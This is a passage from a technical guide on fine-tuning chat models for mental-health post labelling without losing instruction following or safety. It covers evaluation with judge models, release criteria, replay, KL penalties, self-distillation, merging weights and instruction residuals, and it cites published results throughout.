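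The low correlations for safety may partly reflect how similar the models were, since any judge will find it harder to rank models that are nearly equal. The experts' average safety ratings ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, while those for guidance ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. The result is no less relevant for this, because a developer comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version may face the same difficulty. A more serious limitation is that the correlations use averages over 1,000 conversations, so they can't show whether a judge would notice one dangerous reply.

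The seven qualities do not include instruction following. To assess that, the ComplexIF team had three judges score the same replies against specific yes-or-no criteria. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Any two judges agreed on 94 to 96% of individual criteria, but most criteria were easy to pass, and agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. Goldstein and colleagues reported an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1 for their judge against human annotations.

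Human experts don't agree perfectly either. In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) asked four psychologists and a judge model to rate the same therapy conversations with simulated patients. When comparing two systems that had talked to the same patient, the judge agreed with the psychologists' average ratings 67% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Individual psychologists agreed with the average of their colleagues 59% to 68% of the time. The judge did about as well as a psychologist by this measure, but that mostly shows how much raters can disagree about therapy.

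For a regression test, the developer should use the same version of the same judge for both models, hide which model wrote each reply, and ask about one specific requirement at a time. A constant bias in the judge's scores then largely cancels out, unless fine-tuning changes the model's style to one the judge scores higher, as may have happened with GPT-4 in MentalChat16K. For crisis referrals and other safety requirements, the judge can help flag suspicious replies, but people should decide whether they pass.

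### Deciding whether to release the model

It is dangerous to base a release decision on one average score. Suppose a test has 500 prompts, 20 of which involve a crisis, and the developer will accept a drop of up to 5 percentage points. A tuned model that stops giving crisis referrals but does as well as before on the other 480 prompts would drop by 4 points and pass.

A safer rule sets separate limits before the developer sees any results:

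1. For ordinary instructions, the upper end of the 95% interval for the fall must be below a fixed limit, such as 5 points. With 541 prompts, 40 losses and 40 gains, the upper end is 3.2 points, so the model passes. In the earlier example it is 14.9, so the model fails.
2. For each safety-critical instruction, the model must meet an absolute limit on a separate set of prompts, however badly the original did. Zero missed referrals in 300 varied crisis prompts would give 95% confidence that the true rate on similar prompts is below 1%. Zero in 20 would only show that it is below about 14%.
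3. A clinician must review every safety prompt that the original passed and the tuned model failed, and any serious new failure blocks the release.
4. Broken or endless replies must be no more common than before.

The specific numbers are judgment calls, and more failures are acceptable in a tool that drafts notes for a clinician than in one that talks to patients on its own. The developer also needs to avoid using the final test prompts to train the model or to choose between its saved versions. Otherwise the choice will depend partly on luck with those prompts.

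US law adds requirements if the model is part of a medical device. Whether it is depends largely on whether the manufacturer intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. For devices cleared through the common 510(k) route, the manufacturer must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Fine-tuning the model that writes a device's advice could easily be such a change.

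Manufacturers can avoid a new submission for each update by getting the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and how the update reaches users, and it must state the acceptance criteria beforehand. If an updated model doesn't meet those criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update under the plan.

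## Preventing the loss during training

A developer who finds a loss of instruction following can retrain the original model differently. A lower learning rate makes each update smaller but still pushes the model in the same direction. Most other methods either penalise changes in the model's general behaviour or train on domain answers that require less change to the model.

### Replay

Replay mixes general examples into the domain data, and the developer minimises a combined loss:

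L = L_domain + λ · L_replay

L_domain is the loss on the domain answers, L_replay is the loss on the general examples, and λ sets how much the general examples count. If an update improves depression labels but makes general answers less probable, it raises the second term.

MindGuard, the mental-health example, used general text for two-thirds of its continued pretraining data. These 160 million tokens came from RefinedWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. Ji and colleagues trained on the mixture for one epoch at a peak learning rate of 0.00005, then ran SFT for two epochs at 0.000005.

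They also tried SFT without the continued pretraining. Adding continued pretraining raised InternLM2-7B's F1 score for spotting people who may need support from 0.265 to 0.644 on one sensor dataset and from 0.611 to 0.748 on another. But the comparison removes all the continued pretraining, so it doesn't show what the general web text contributed. Measuring that would take a third run, with continued pretraining on the 80 million domain tokens alone. The team also started from a base model, which had little instruction following for the web text to protect.

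Someone starting from a chat model needs general instructions with answers rather than web pages. In the best controlled test, *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights on 9,600 short questions and answers, once with facts from engineering documents and once with facts from new biomedical articles. Plain SFT lowered IFEval scores by an average of 45 points, and SmolLM3-3B fell from 71% to 9% after the biomedical training. The median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Asked for a letter in all lower case urging a friend to vote, SmolLM3 wrote a single sentence that began with a capital.

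The replay data consisted of 9,600 general prompts covering instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. Each update used 32 domain examples and 32 general ones, with λ set to 0.25.

| General examples | Change in IFEval | Average fall, five general tests | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Prompts with the dataset's answers | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
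| Prompts with the model's own answers | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |

Replay prevented most of the loss, and the models learned roughly as many new facts as they did without it. Replaying answers that the model had written once, before training began, prevented more of the loss than replaying the dataset's answers. Replaying the dataset's answers also lowered SmolLM3's MMLU score by 18 points in one domain and 12 in the other.

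General instruction data is meant to prevent the loss of instruction following, but it can cause that loss if its answers are poor. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the Alpaca instruction data and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, the share of its replies that a judge model prefers to a reference model's. The win rate fell from 82.9% to 26.3% with full fine-tuning and to 26.5% with LoRA. When they used GPT-4's answers to Alpaca-style instructions instead, it fell only to 74.0% and 70.7%. Llama 2 Chat already gave better answers than those in the Alpaca data, so training on them mostly taught it to answer worse.

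A developer who has no suitable prompts can have the model write them. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), the model sees a few example instructions with answers and writes new ones. A second step refines the answers, and a selection of the results goes into the training data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reconstructs general instruction data from the model, then mixes it with the domain data.

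Replay can even help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing in generic web text helped as much as having 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics data or 1.09 times as much code.

Replay takes more computing time, since each update handles twice as many examples. Each of Shi's models also had to write about 3 million tokens of general answers, though the same set served both domains. The biomedical runs still took at most 2.22 GPU-hours each. A bigger concern is that the general tests resembled the replay prompts, and Shi and colleagues didn't test whether safety behaviour or the ability to handle long inputs survived. Replaying the model's own answers also preserves its faults, so a model that often omitted crisis referrals before training will probably keep omitting them.

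### A penalty for moving away from the original

Another way to hold a model in place is to penalise differences between its predictions and the original model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The sum covers every token k that could come next. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they separate. The training loss becomes

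L + β · KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning commonly uses this version and computes it on replies that the new model writes during training. With saved text, as in replay, researchers usually swap the two distributions and use KL(p_old ‖ p_new).

The size of the KL penalty depends on the order of the two distributions. In the earlier example, the original model opens its answer with "Yes" 20% of the time, "No" 20%, and "Based" 60%. If training changes these shares to 49%, 49% and 2%, KL(p_new ‖ p_old) is 0.81 and KL(p_old ‖ p_new) is 1.68. The second version penalises the change more heavily because the trained model has nearly stopped opening with "Based", which the original did often.

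Either way, the penalty directly protects only the kind of text it is computed on. Shi and colleagues applied the same penalty, KL(p_old ‖ p_new) with a strength of 0.25, to three kinds of text:

| Text used for the penalty | Change in IFEval | Average fall, five general tests |
|---|---|---|
| The domain answers | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text the model wrote with no prompt or chat template | −14.2 | 9.2 |
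| The model's own answers to general instructions | −2.6 | 2.4 |

The penalty barely protected instruction following when it was computed on the domain answers. It opposed the domain loss on the same tokens, and it covered only about a tenth as many tokens as in the other two runs. Computing the penalty only on the "Yes" and "No" labels would be the equivalent mistake for a mental-health classifier.

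If the model wrote the saved answers itself, the penalty adds little. Training on those answers with the ordinary loss gave an average fall of 3.1 points, compared with 2.4 with the penalty. The ordinary loss has the same effect on average, but its updates are noisier because it treats the one token the model happened to pick as the only right answer. Unlike the penalty, it doesn't require running the original model alongside the new one.

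The choice between the ordinary loss and a KL penalty matters much more when the replay text comes from another source. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and used pretraining text from another model family, OLMo 3, for replay. Applying the ordinary loss to this text caused more forgetting than using no replay, while a KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. They suggest that the ordinary loss forces the model to learn the unfamiliar text, whereas the penalty only keeps its predictions from changing. However, they measured forgetting with MMLU and two similar tests, none of which covers instruction following.

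A penalty can't help much if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights on English and then trained them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, however strong the penalty. This limit is unlikely to affect a 7- or 8-billion-weight model, because the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 was trained on far fewer than 17,000 tokens per weight, and learning to label posts probably takes much less room than learning a language.

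Too strong a penalty also slows learning. When Shi and colleagues raised the penalty strength from 0.25 to 4, Qwen3-4B forgot slightly less, but its gain on the new facts fell by a quarter.

### Domain answers in the model's own words

Wu and colleagues' Python experiment showed that a model can train on its own correct solutions without the damage that the dataset's solutions cause. But a model can't always solve the new task by itself, so self-distillation gives it the right answer and prompts it to rewrite that answer in its own words.

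Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, gave the original model each instruction with the dataset's answer as a reference, and asked it to write its own response using the reference as a guide. If x is the instruction, y the dataset's answer and ỹ the rewritten one, then

ỹ ~ p_old( · | x, y), and the new loss is L = −log p_new(ỹ | x)

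The "~" in ỹ means that the original model generated it. The new model never receives the reference during training. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final result in ỹ with the one in y and kept the dataset's answer if the results differed.

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA. Before training, its AlpacaEval win rate was 66.0%. (Lyu and colleagues report 82.9% for the same model, so win rates are comparable only within a study.)

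| Training data | Win rate, dataset's answers | Win rate, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to software functions | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| Code | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Alpaca's general instructions | 27.6% | 65.1% |

Training on the rewritten mathematics answers also improved mathematics accuracy, to 34.4% from 31.9% with the original answers. Safety recovered less. The untuned model replied safely to 88.9% of harmful requests that came with text designed to defeat its refusals. This fell to 54.8% after training on the original mathematics answers and to 65.6% after training on the rewritten ones.

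Self-distillation looks weaker in the comparison by Shi and colleagues. General scores fell by an average of 11.5 points with self-distillation, compared with 28.1 with plain SFT and 2.4 with replay. The self-distilled models also learned slightly fewer of the new facts. Self-distillation rewords the domain answers, but the model is still trained on only one kind of task.

Self-distillation has almost nothing to rewrite in labelled posts when the prompt asks only for "yes" or "no", because the answer should be that one word. It becomes useful when the prompt also asks for reasons, because the model can write them itself instead of learning another model's style. The model must be given the label to do this, and if the label is wrong, it will probably write plausible reasons for the wrong answer. A program can check that the label in the answer matches the dataset, but a person has to check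 that the reasons fit the post.

The cost is one generated answer per training example, before training starts.

### Training on the model's own attempts

In on-policy training, the model keeps writing its own answers to the training prompts, and a program scores them. For labelled posts, an answer could score 1 if its label matches the dataset's and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

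Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training causes less forgetting than SFT because it finds a solution close to the original model. If the dataset labels a post as stressed, "Yes", "Yes, the writer seems stressed" and "The post suggests stress, so yes" are all correct answers. SFT pulls the model towards whichever version is in the dataset, while on-policy training reinforces the versions the model already tends to write.

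In one study, researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Reinforcement learning left scores on general tests, including IFEval, almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them as it improved performance on the new task. On the chemistry questions, training only on correct answers generated by the current model preserved its abilities about as well as a full reinforcement learning method that also makes wrong answers less likely.

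Shenfeld and colleagues predicted forgetting from KL(p_old ‖ p_new) measured on the new task alone. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. A large divergence on the new task may be a good warning that training has changed the model too much, but penalising it there may not help much, since the similar penalty that Shi and colleagues tried barely did. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that the link between divergence and forgetting didn't always hold.

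One of the tasks on which Chen and colleagues trained chat models was answering MMLU questions, which is close to labelling. They then tested the models on other abilities, such as instruction following, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model | Training | Gain on MMLU | Average fall on other tests |
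|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 14.6 | −0.2 (a slight rise) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | SFT | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 8.4 | 0.2 |

Reinforcement learning seems to protect the models mainly by having them learn from answers they generate during training. The KL penalty wasn't what protected them, since removing it usually made little difference.

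The answers have to come from a fairly current version of the model. When Chen and colleagues generated correct answers once, with the original model, and used them for SFT, the models still forgot a lot. This seems to conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues and of Yang, Pang and colleagues. The learning rate may explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues normally used 0.0001 for this comparison, which is high. At 0.00001, the models forgot less but also learned less, even over ten epochs.

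Generating new answers at the start of each epoch worked much better. Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters trained this way matched or beat those trained with ordinary SFT on the target task, with little or no forgetting. The developer runs the current model on the training prompts, keeps the correct answers, trains on them for an epoch and repeats. The method needs no reinforcement learning software.

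The method has two drawbacks for mental-health labels. The model learns nothing from a post if none of its attempts gives the right label, and those are often the posts it most needs to learn from. On a yes-or-no task, bad reasoning leads to the right label by luck about half the time, and the program then rewards it. The method also takes longer than SFT because generating answers is slow, especially if the model writes several for each post.

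### Giving some tokens less weight

Token reweighting changes how much each token of the training answer counts:

L = −Σ w_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

In ordinary SFT, every weight w_t is 1. Wu and colleagues set the weight to 0 for improbable tokens, and Diao and colleagues made it larger where the original prediction was uncertain. Both methods reduced forgetting in the experiments described earlier. Reweighting needs no extra data and hardly any extra computation.

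DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, doesn't always work. When Shi and colleagues tried it, the models gained only 2.9 points on the new facts and lost 30.6 on the general tests, slightly more than they lost with plain SFT.

DFT's weighting may explain why the models learned so little. Ordinary SFT pushes up the score of a correct token by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and DFT multiplies this push by p. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of only about 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.25. New facts consist largely of improbable tokens, while the short, direct style of the answers consists of fairly probable ones, so the models may have learned the style but not the facts.

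Labels would have a similar problem. If a model is 99% sure that a post shows no depression but a clinician has labelled it "Yes", all three methods would give that label almost no weight. This helps when the label is wrong, but when it is right, the model would learn little from the kind of case the developer collected the data for.

### Different prompts for training and use

Lyu and colleagues found that including safety instructions, such as "be respectful and don't give dangerous advice", in the system prompt during fine-tuning can make the model less safe. They found it better to leave these instructions out of training and add them only when the model is in use.

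They tested this with 400 direct requests for harmful content. The table shows how often each model gave a fully harmful answer when given safety instructions at the time of use.

| Model and training data | Before training | Safety instructions in training and use | Safety instructions in use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, school mathematics | 0.0% | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, patients' questions to doctors | 1.1% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
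| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school mathematics | 0.8% | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, school mathematics | 4.5% | 48.0% | 19.0% |

The second row is the closest to counselling data, and there the change did not reduce performance on the medical task. In the first row, accuracy in mathematics was 30.0% with the change and 33.5% without it. The method has limits, since Mistral still gave harmful answers about four times as often as before.

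The explanation is uncertain. A model trained with the safety instructions present may get used to complying with requests whenever it sees them, and leaving them out of training may preserve their original effect.

This applies to the wording of the standing instructions, not to the chat template's markers. Llama 2 trained and used without its normal markers gave harmful answers to 40% or 58% of requests, depending on the format, compared with 11% with the markers and no safety instructions.

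Lyu and colleagues also added 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies to the mathematics data. This nearly eliminated harmful answers to similar requests. But on 100 requests that began like mathematics problems and ended with a harmful demand, the model trained and used with the safety instructions still gave harmful answers 12% of the time. Adding crisis examples to mental-health data could similarly work for plain statements of suicidal intent but not for a hint in the middle of a question about sleep.

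All these results concern harmful requests. Leaving other rules out of training, such as a word limit or a ban on naming diagnoses, would plausibly also preserve their effect, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Several tasks from one labelled post

The simplest way to stop a model from always giving a label is to ask it for different things. Take the invented post from earlier, "Third night awake before the exam and my hands won't stop shaking", which has the label "stressed".

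| Request | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the writer stressed? Reply yes or no. | Yes | Label |
| Return 1 for stress and 0 for no stress. | 1 | Label |
| Return JSON with the field "stressed". | {"stressed": true} | Label |
| Quote the phrases that suggest stress, one per line. | Third night awake / my hands won't stop shaking | Model, with a check that both phrases are in the post |
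| Summarise the post in at most 12 words. | The writer can't sleep and is trembling before an exam. | Model, with a word count |
| Give the label, then exactly two reasons. | Stressed, followed by two numbered reasons | Model, with checks on the label and the count |
| Reply to the writer in two sentences, without giving a label. | Two supportive sentences | Model, with human review of a sample |

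A model that starts every answer with "Yes" now has a high loss on the other requests. To keep the loss low, a model has to use the request as well as the post.

The wording of each request should also vary, as should its placement before or after the post. MentaLLaMA used one question template per dataset, which was apparently not enough variety.

Differences in answer length can unbalance training across tasks. Suppose 4,800 examples have one-token labels and 3,200 have 60-token summaries. The labels make up 60% of the examples but only 2.4% of the answer tokens, and some training software gives every token in a batch equal weight. The model could then learn summaries well but labels badly. Averaging the loss within each answer first, as Shi and colleagues did, gives a label as much weight as a summary.

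Turning one post into several tasks is sensible but untested on mental-health data. The idea follows from the research on format specialisation, and it takes little human effort because programs can write and check many of the answers. It isn't a substitute for replay, because every prompt still contains an emotional post. A model could learn to follow varied requests about posts and still get worse at unrelated tasks, such as writing a shopping list.

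### A recipe for 10,000 labelled posts

Suppose a developer has an 8-billion-parameter chat model and 10,000 posts with yes-or-no labels for depression. The first step is to train a version on the posts and labels as they are and run the regression test, because training on labels may do no harm, as with Qwen3-8B. This run is quick and gives the developer a baseline for the next version.

If the plain version does lose instruction following, these settings are a reasonable start:

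| Choice | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the posts | 8,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings, 1,000 for the final test, with no author in two groups | Judgement |
| Domain prompts | 4,800 requests for a label in several formats, 3,200 for other tasks | Judgement |
| Longer domain answers | The original chat model writes them, and programs check them | Evidence from mathematics, code and factual questions |
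| General prompts | 8,000 on varied subjects, answered once by the original model | Evidence for using its own answers, judgement on the number |
| Crisis prompts | 400 of the 8,000, with a clinician approving or rewriting each reply | Judgement, with partial support from the work on harmful requests |
| Each update | 32 domain and 32 general examples, with λ = 0.25 | Evidence from models with 3 to 4 billion weights |
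| Learning rate | Try 0.000001, 0.000003 and 0.00001 | Evidence for low rates, judgement on the exact values |
| Length of training | Two epochs, or 500 updates, saving a version every 50 | Judgement |
| Chat template | The model's own markers throughout | Evidence |
| Safety instructions | Absent in training, present in use | Evidence for harmful requests, judgement for other rules |

Training on the saved general answers with the ordinary loss is easier than using the KL penalty, and it protected the smaller models nearly as well. With full fine-tuning, the penalty requires a second copy of the model, which takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. LoRA avoids the second copy because switching off the adapter restores the original model. But Shi and colleagues tested replay only with full fine-tuning, so the suggestion to combine it with LoRA is another judgement rather than one of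 their findings.

The token limit for the general answers should be high enough to let them finish. Shi and colleagues set it at 512 tokens, which cut off between a third and two-fifths of the answers. A truncated answer doesn't train the model to stop, so a limit of 1,024 tokens seems safer.

Training would take about 7 or 8 GPU-hours for each learning rate on similar hardware. This estimate is based on how long the biomedical runs took and assumes that training time grows in proportion to the model's size and the number of updates. Writing the general answers takes extra time, but the developer only has to do it once.

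The developer should choose among the saved versions by checking both labelling accuracy and instruction following on the 1,000 posts set aside for this and on some general prompts outside the replay set. If instruction following still falls too far, the developer can next try raising λ to 1 and generating new domain answers at the start of each epoch. The developer can also merge the tuned weights with the original ones after training.

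## Restoring instruction following after training, or avoiding fine-tuning

Merging the tuned weights with the original ones is a sensible first repair for a model that has stopped following instructions. It takes minutes and needs no training data, so people who downloaded a model that someone else tuned can also do it.

### Weight interpolation

The simplest merge picks a point on the straight line between the two models:

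θ(α) = θ_chat + α(θ_tuned − θ_chat)

θ_chat is the full set of weights in the original chat model, θ_tuned is the same set after fine-tuning, and α is the share of the change to keep. If fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.0210 to 0.0250, α = 0.5 gives 0.0230 and α = 0.25 gives 0.0220. The formula uses the same α for every weight.

Half the change can be enough for the new task and too little to spoil the old ones. In the earlier invented example, training raised the score of "Yes" by 8 on labelling prompts. It also raised it by 7.2 on a request for a three-point summary, where "1" had led by 6.4. If scores move in proportion to the weights, α = 0.5 halves these increases to 4 and 3.6. On a labelling prompt, "Yes" started out a third as likely as "Based" and is now about 18 times as likely. On the summary request, "1" still leads by 2.8, which makes it about 16 times as likely as "Yes". The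 merged model therefore starts both answers correctly. (Real scores follow the weights only roughly. Merging also weakens what the model learned about posts, so a post that the original model labelled wrongly with great confidence may get its old label back.)

To choose α, a developer merges at several values, tests each result on domain examples and on instruction prompts, and plots one score against the other. Suppose the results are:

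| α | Depression labels, balanced accuracy | Instruction prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 62% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 71% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 79% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 61% |
| 1 (tuned) | 79% | 34% |

The developer can drop α = 0 and α = 1, because another setting beats each of them on both scores. If a 5-point fall in instruction following is acceptable, 0.5 is the best remaining setting, and a second round of tests could try values between 0.5 and 0.75. The chosen model then needs a final test on prompts that weren't used to choose α.

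In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) plotted such a curve for a clinical model. They continued pretraining the Llama 3.1 8B base model on hospital notes, medical papers and guidelines, then merged the result with Meta's chat version in steps of 10%. The clinical model scored 69.0% on medical questions and 22.4% on IFEval, and the chat model scored 68.5% and 52.5%. A merge with 70% of the chat model scored 69.7% and 51.7%. They used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two sets of weights to keep their overall size steady, though the arc is almost a straight line for closely related models.

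This result is modest because the clinical model was only half a point ahead of the chat model on medical questions, so the merge had almost no domain advantage to lose. The clinical model also came from a base model, and its low IFEval score is mostly due to its lack of chat training. However, merging was much faster than instruction tuning. Nine merges took 40 minutes, while instruction tuning the clinical model on 409,593 medical examples took 18 hours and 20 minutes on the same type of GPU. Before any further training, the merged model beat the instruction-tuned one on four of five clinical writing tasks and practically tied on the fifth.

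Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested merging on a harder problem in *Inject, Align, Recover*. They trained Qwen3 chat models to answer questions about a document collection from memory, which seriously damaged the models, and then merged each one with its original. The table gives scores for the original, tuned and merged models, in that order.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval | MMLU |
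|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 → 57.5 → 56.8 | 87.6 → 50.6 → 62.2 | 65.3 → 18.5 → 26.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.4 → 60.5 → 59.6 | 90.0 → 53.5 → 67.5 | 72.5 → 40.3 → 67.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.2 → 63.9 → 62.8 | 87.5 → 53.0 → 67.0 | 74.8 → 63.0 → 74.5 |

Merging won back between 31% and 41% of the lost IFEval points and cost about one point of domain accuracy. That is a good exchange, but the merged models still follow instructions much worse than the originals. (The tuned 8B model's MMLU score is below the 25% that guessing earns, so many of its answers were probably in an unusable form.)

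Part of the shortfall comes from how Kou and colleagues chose among their 12 candidate merges. Before looking at the test set, they decided to reject any candidate that scored more than one point below ordinary SFT on domain accuracy or failed to beat ordinary SFT's average on general tests. Among the remaining candidates, they prioritized domain accuracy and used general ability to separate near-ties. The winner in all three cases was TIES, set to keep the largest 30% of the weight changes and discard the rest. A developer who started from a minimum IFEval score would probably keep less of the weight change and recover more instruction following.

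No single ratio of tuned to original weights suits every model. *Soro* (2026), on a Tajik chatbot built on Gemma 3, found that about 80% tuned and 20% original weights worked best at both model sizes. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, merged German medical models with the chat models they came from. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on German medical tests rose from 59.1% to 64.9% after continued pretraining and to 65.3% after the merge. But the merge only partly restored instruction following. It also led to longer answers and some mixing of languages, which a clinic that asked for German would count as another failure to follow instructions.

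### Instruction residuals

Continued pretraining on raw clinical text allows a different calculation. The developer trains the base model and leaves the chat model alone, then adds the difference between the two published versions:

θ_new = θ_continued + (θ_chat − θ_base)

*Chat Vector* (2023) introduced the term "chat vector" for the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's weights. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, call it an instruction residual. This difference is added to the base model's weights after continued pretraining. For example, if a weight is 0.0200 in the base model, 0.0210 in the chat model and 0.0230 after continued pretraining, the new weight is 0.0230 + (0.0210 − 0.0200) = 0.0240.

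Jindal and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of recent news. The IFEval column shows the share of prompts passed under strict scoring. The mathematics columns show GSM8K scores. The first counts correct answers in any format, and the second counts only those in the expected format.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics, any layout | Mathematics, expected layout |
|---|---|---|---|
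| Chat model, unchanged | 35.3 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Chat model, then news | 22.6 | 68.0 | 55.4 |
| Base model, then news | 9.8 | 47.1 | 39.0 |
| Base model, then news, plus residual | 37.5 | 73.2 | 49.5 |

Training the chat model on raw text lowered its IFEval score by more than a third, while adding the residual to the updated base model gave it all of the original chat model's instruction-following ability, as measured by IFEval. However, about a third of the new model's correct mathematics answers were in the wrong format (last column), a problem IFEval did not detect, even though the prompt included five worked examples. A regression test is therefore still necessary after adding the residual.

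The same sum can be written as θ_chat + (θ_continued − θ_base), which adds the domain change to the chat model. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) describes this version for LoRA, where the developer trains an adapter on the base model and attaches it to the chat model. *GIFT* (2026) refines this method by weighting the base model's loss using the chat model's confidence in each training token, so that the adapter fits the chat model better.

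Both calculations work position by position, so the models need the same architecture. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and Qwen2.5-7B has about 152,000, so some of their weight matrices differ in shape.

The models also need a common origin, because two networks can do the same thing with their internal units in a different order. Suppose a network has two units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. In the first copy, unit 1 receives x and unit 2 receives −x, and the output is 2 × unit 1 + 5 × unit 2. The second copy swaps the units and their multipliers, so it gives the same output for every x. Averaging the two copies sets both incoming weights to zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every x. Models that descend from one base model keep their units in matching positions, at least while their weights stay close together.

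A residual can also come from a closely related model. Jindal and colleagues took a published model that someone else had tuned from the Llama 3 base to answer questions about documents. Adding the Llama 3 residual raised its strict IFEval score from 20.9% to 32.9%, and adding the Llama 3.1 residual instead raised it to 39.7%. The method did little for Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights, but that test only moved residuals between Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5. Qwen 2's chat version was less than two points better than its base, so there was little to transfer.

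MentaLLaMA-7B was trained from the Llama 2 base model, so a developer could try adding the weight difference between Llama 2 7B Chat and that base, which would take little compute. This would not suit the MentaLLaMA models that started from Llama 2 Chat, because it would add Meta's chat training a second time. Those models should be interpolated with the chat model instead, and Mental-Alpaca with Alpaca once someone has the complete weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), an early work on adding weight differences, multiplies the added difference by a scale, which a developer can choose in the same way as α.

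### A second round of instruction tuning

If merging restores too little instruction following, the developer can train the fine-tuned model again on general instructions. A short round might be enough, because evidence suggests that narrow training often suppresses an ability before erasing it.

There is little direct evidence on restoring instruction following in mental-health models. *coTherapist* (2026) describes a small Llama model that became warm and casual after LoRA training on therapist-style dialogues. Training on about 24,000 generated therapy instructions instead made it more structured but less warm, and a second round of tuning on top of the dialogue version balanced structure and warmth. These are observations of style rather than scores. The generated instructions were all about therapy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second round restores general instruction following.

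*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) measured recovery after pruning, which removes part of a model's weights, rather than after fine-tuning. General instruction data raised the average score by 0.010 and domain data by 0.005, and general data did better even on domain tests. Most of the recovery was in instruction following. The gains are small, and a pruned model may not respond like a fine-tuned one.

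A reasonable first attempt would use one or two thousand general prompts answered by the original chat model, mixed with some domain examples so that the model doesn't lose the new task. These numbers are a judgment. Many of the prompts should ask for a particular structure, because in the biomedical and engineering experiments by Shi and colleagues, ordinary SFT lowered the IFEval pass rate by 11 points on length limits but by at least 55 on formats, required openings and endings, and similar requests. Someone who still has the domain data is usually better off starting again with replay, which has much stronger evidence.

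### Switching the change on and off

A model fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter needs no repair if the software attaches the adapter only for one task. With the adapter off, the model follows instructions as well as it did before fine-tuning. A screening app could switch the adapter on to label a message, then switch it off and give the label to the original model, which writes the reply. The original model has to process the message again, because the intermediate results from the first pass depend on the adapter. The model can still fail on an unexpected request while the adapter is on, so the app should control when it is used.

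Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, reverse the arrangement. They leave the tuned model as it is and add a small side network that corrects it on general prompts:

h_repaired = h + λ(x) · h_side

Here h is the tuned model's final hidden state, and h_side is the correction. λ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x, and training pushes it towards 1 on general prompts and 0 on domain prompts. The side network adds only about 0.13% to the model's size. Another network generates the side network's weights by comparing the tuned and original models' hidden states on 150 general prompts, so each newly tuned model needs no repair training of its own.

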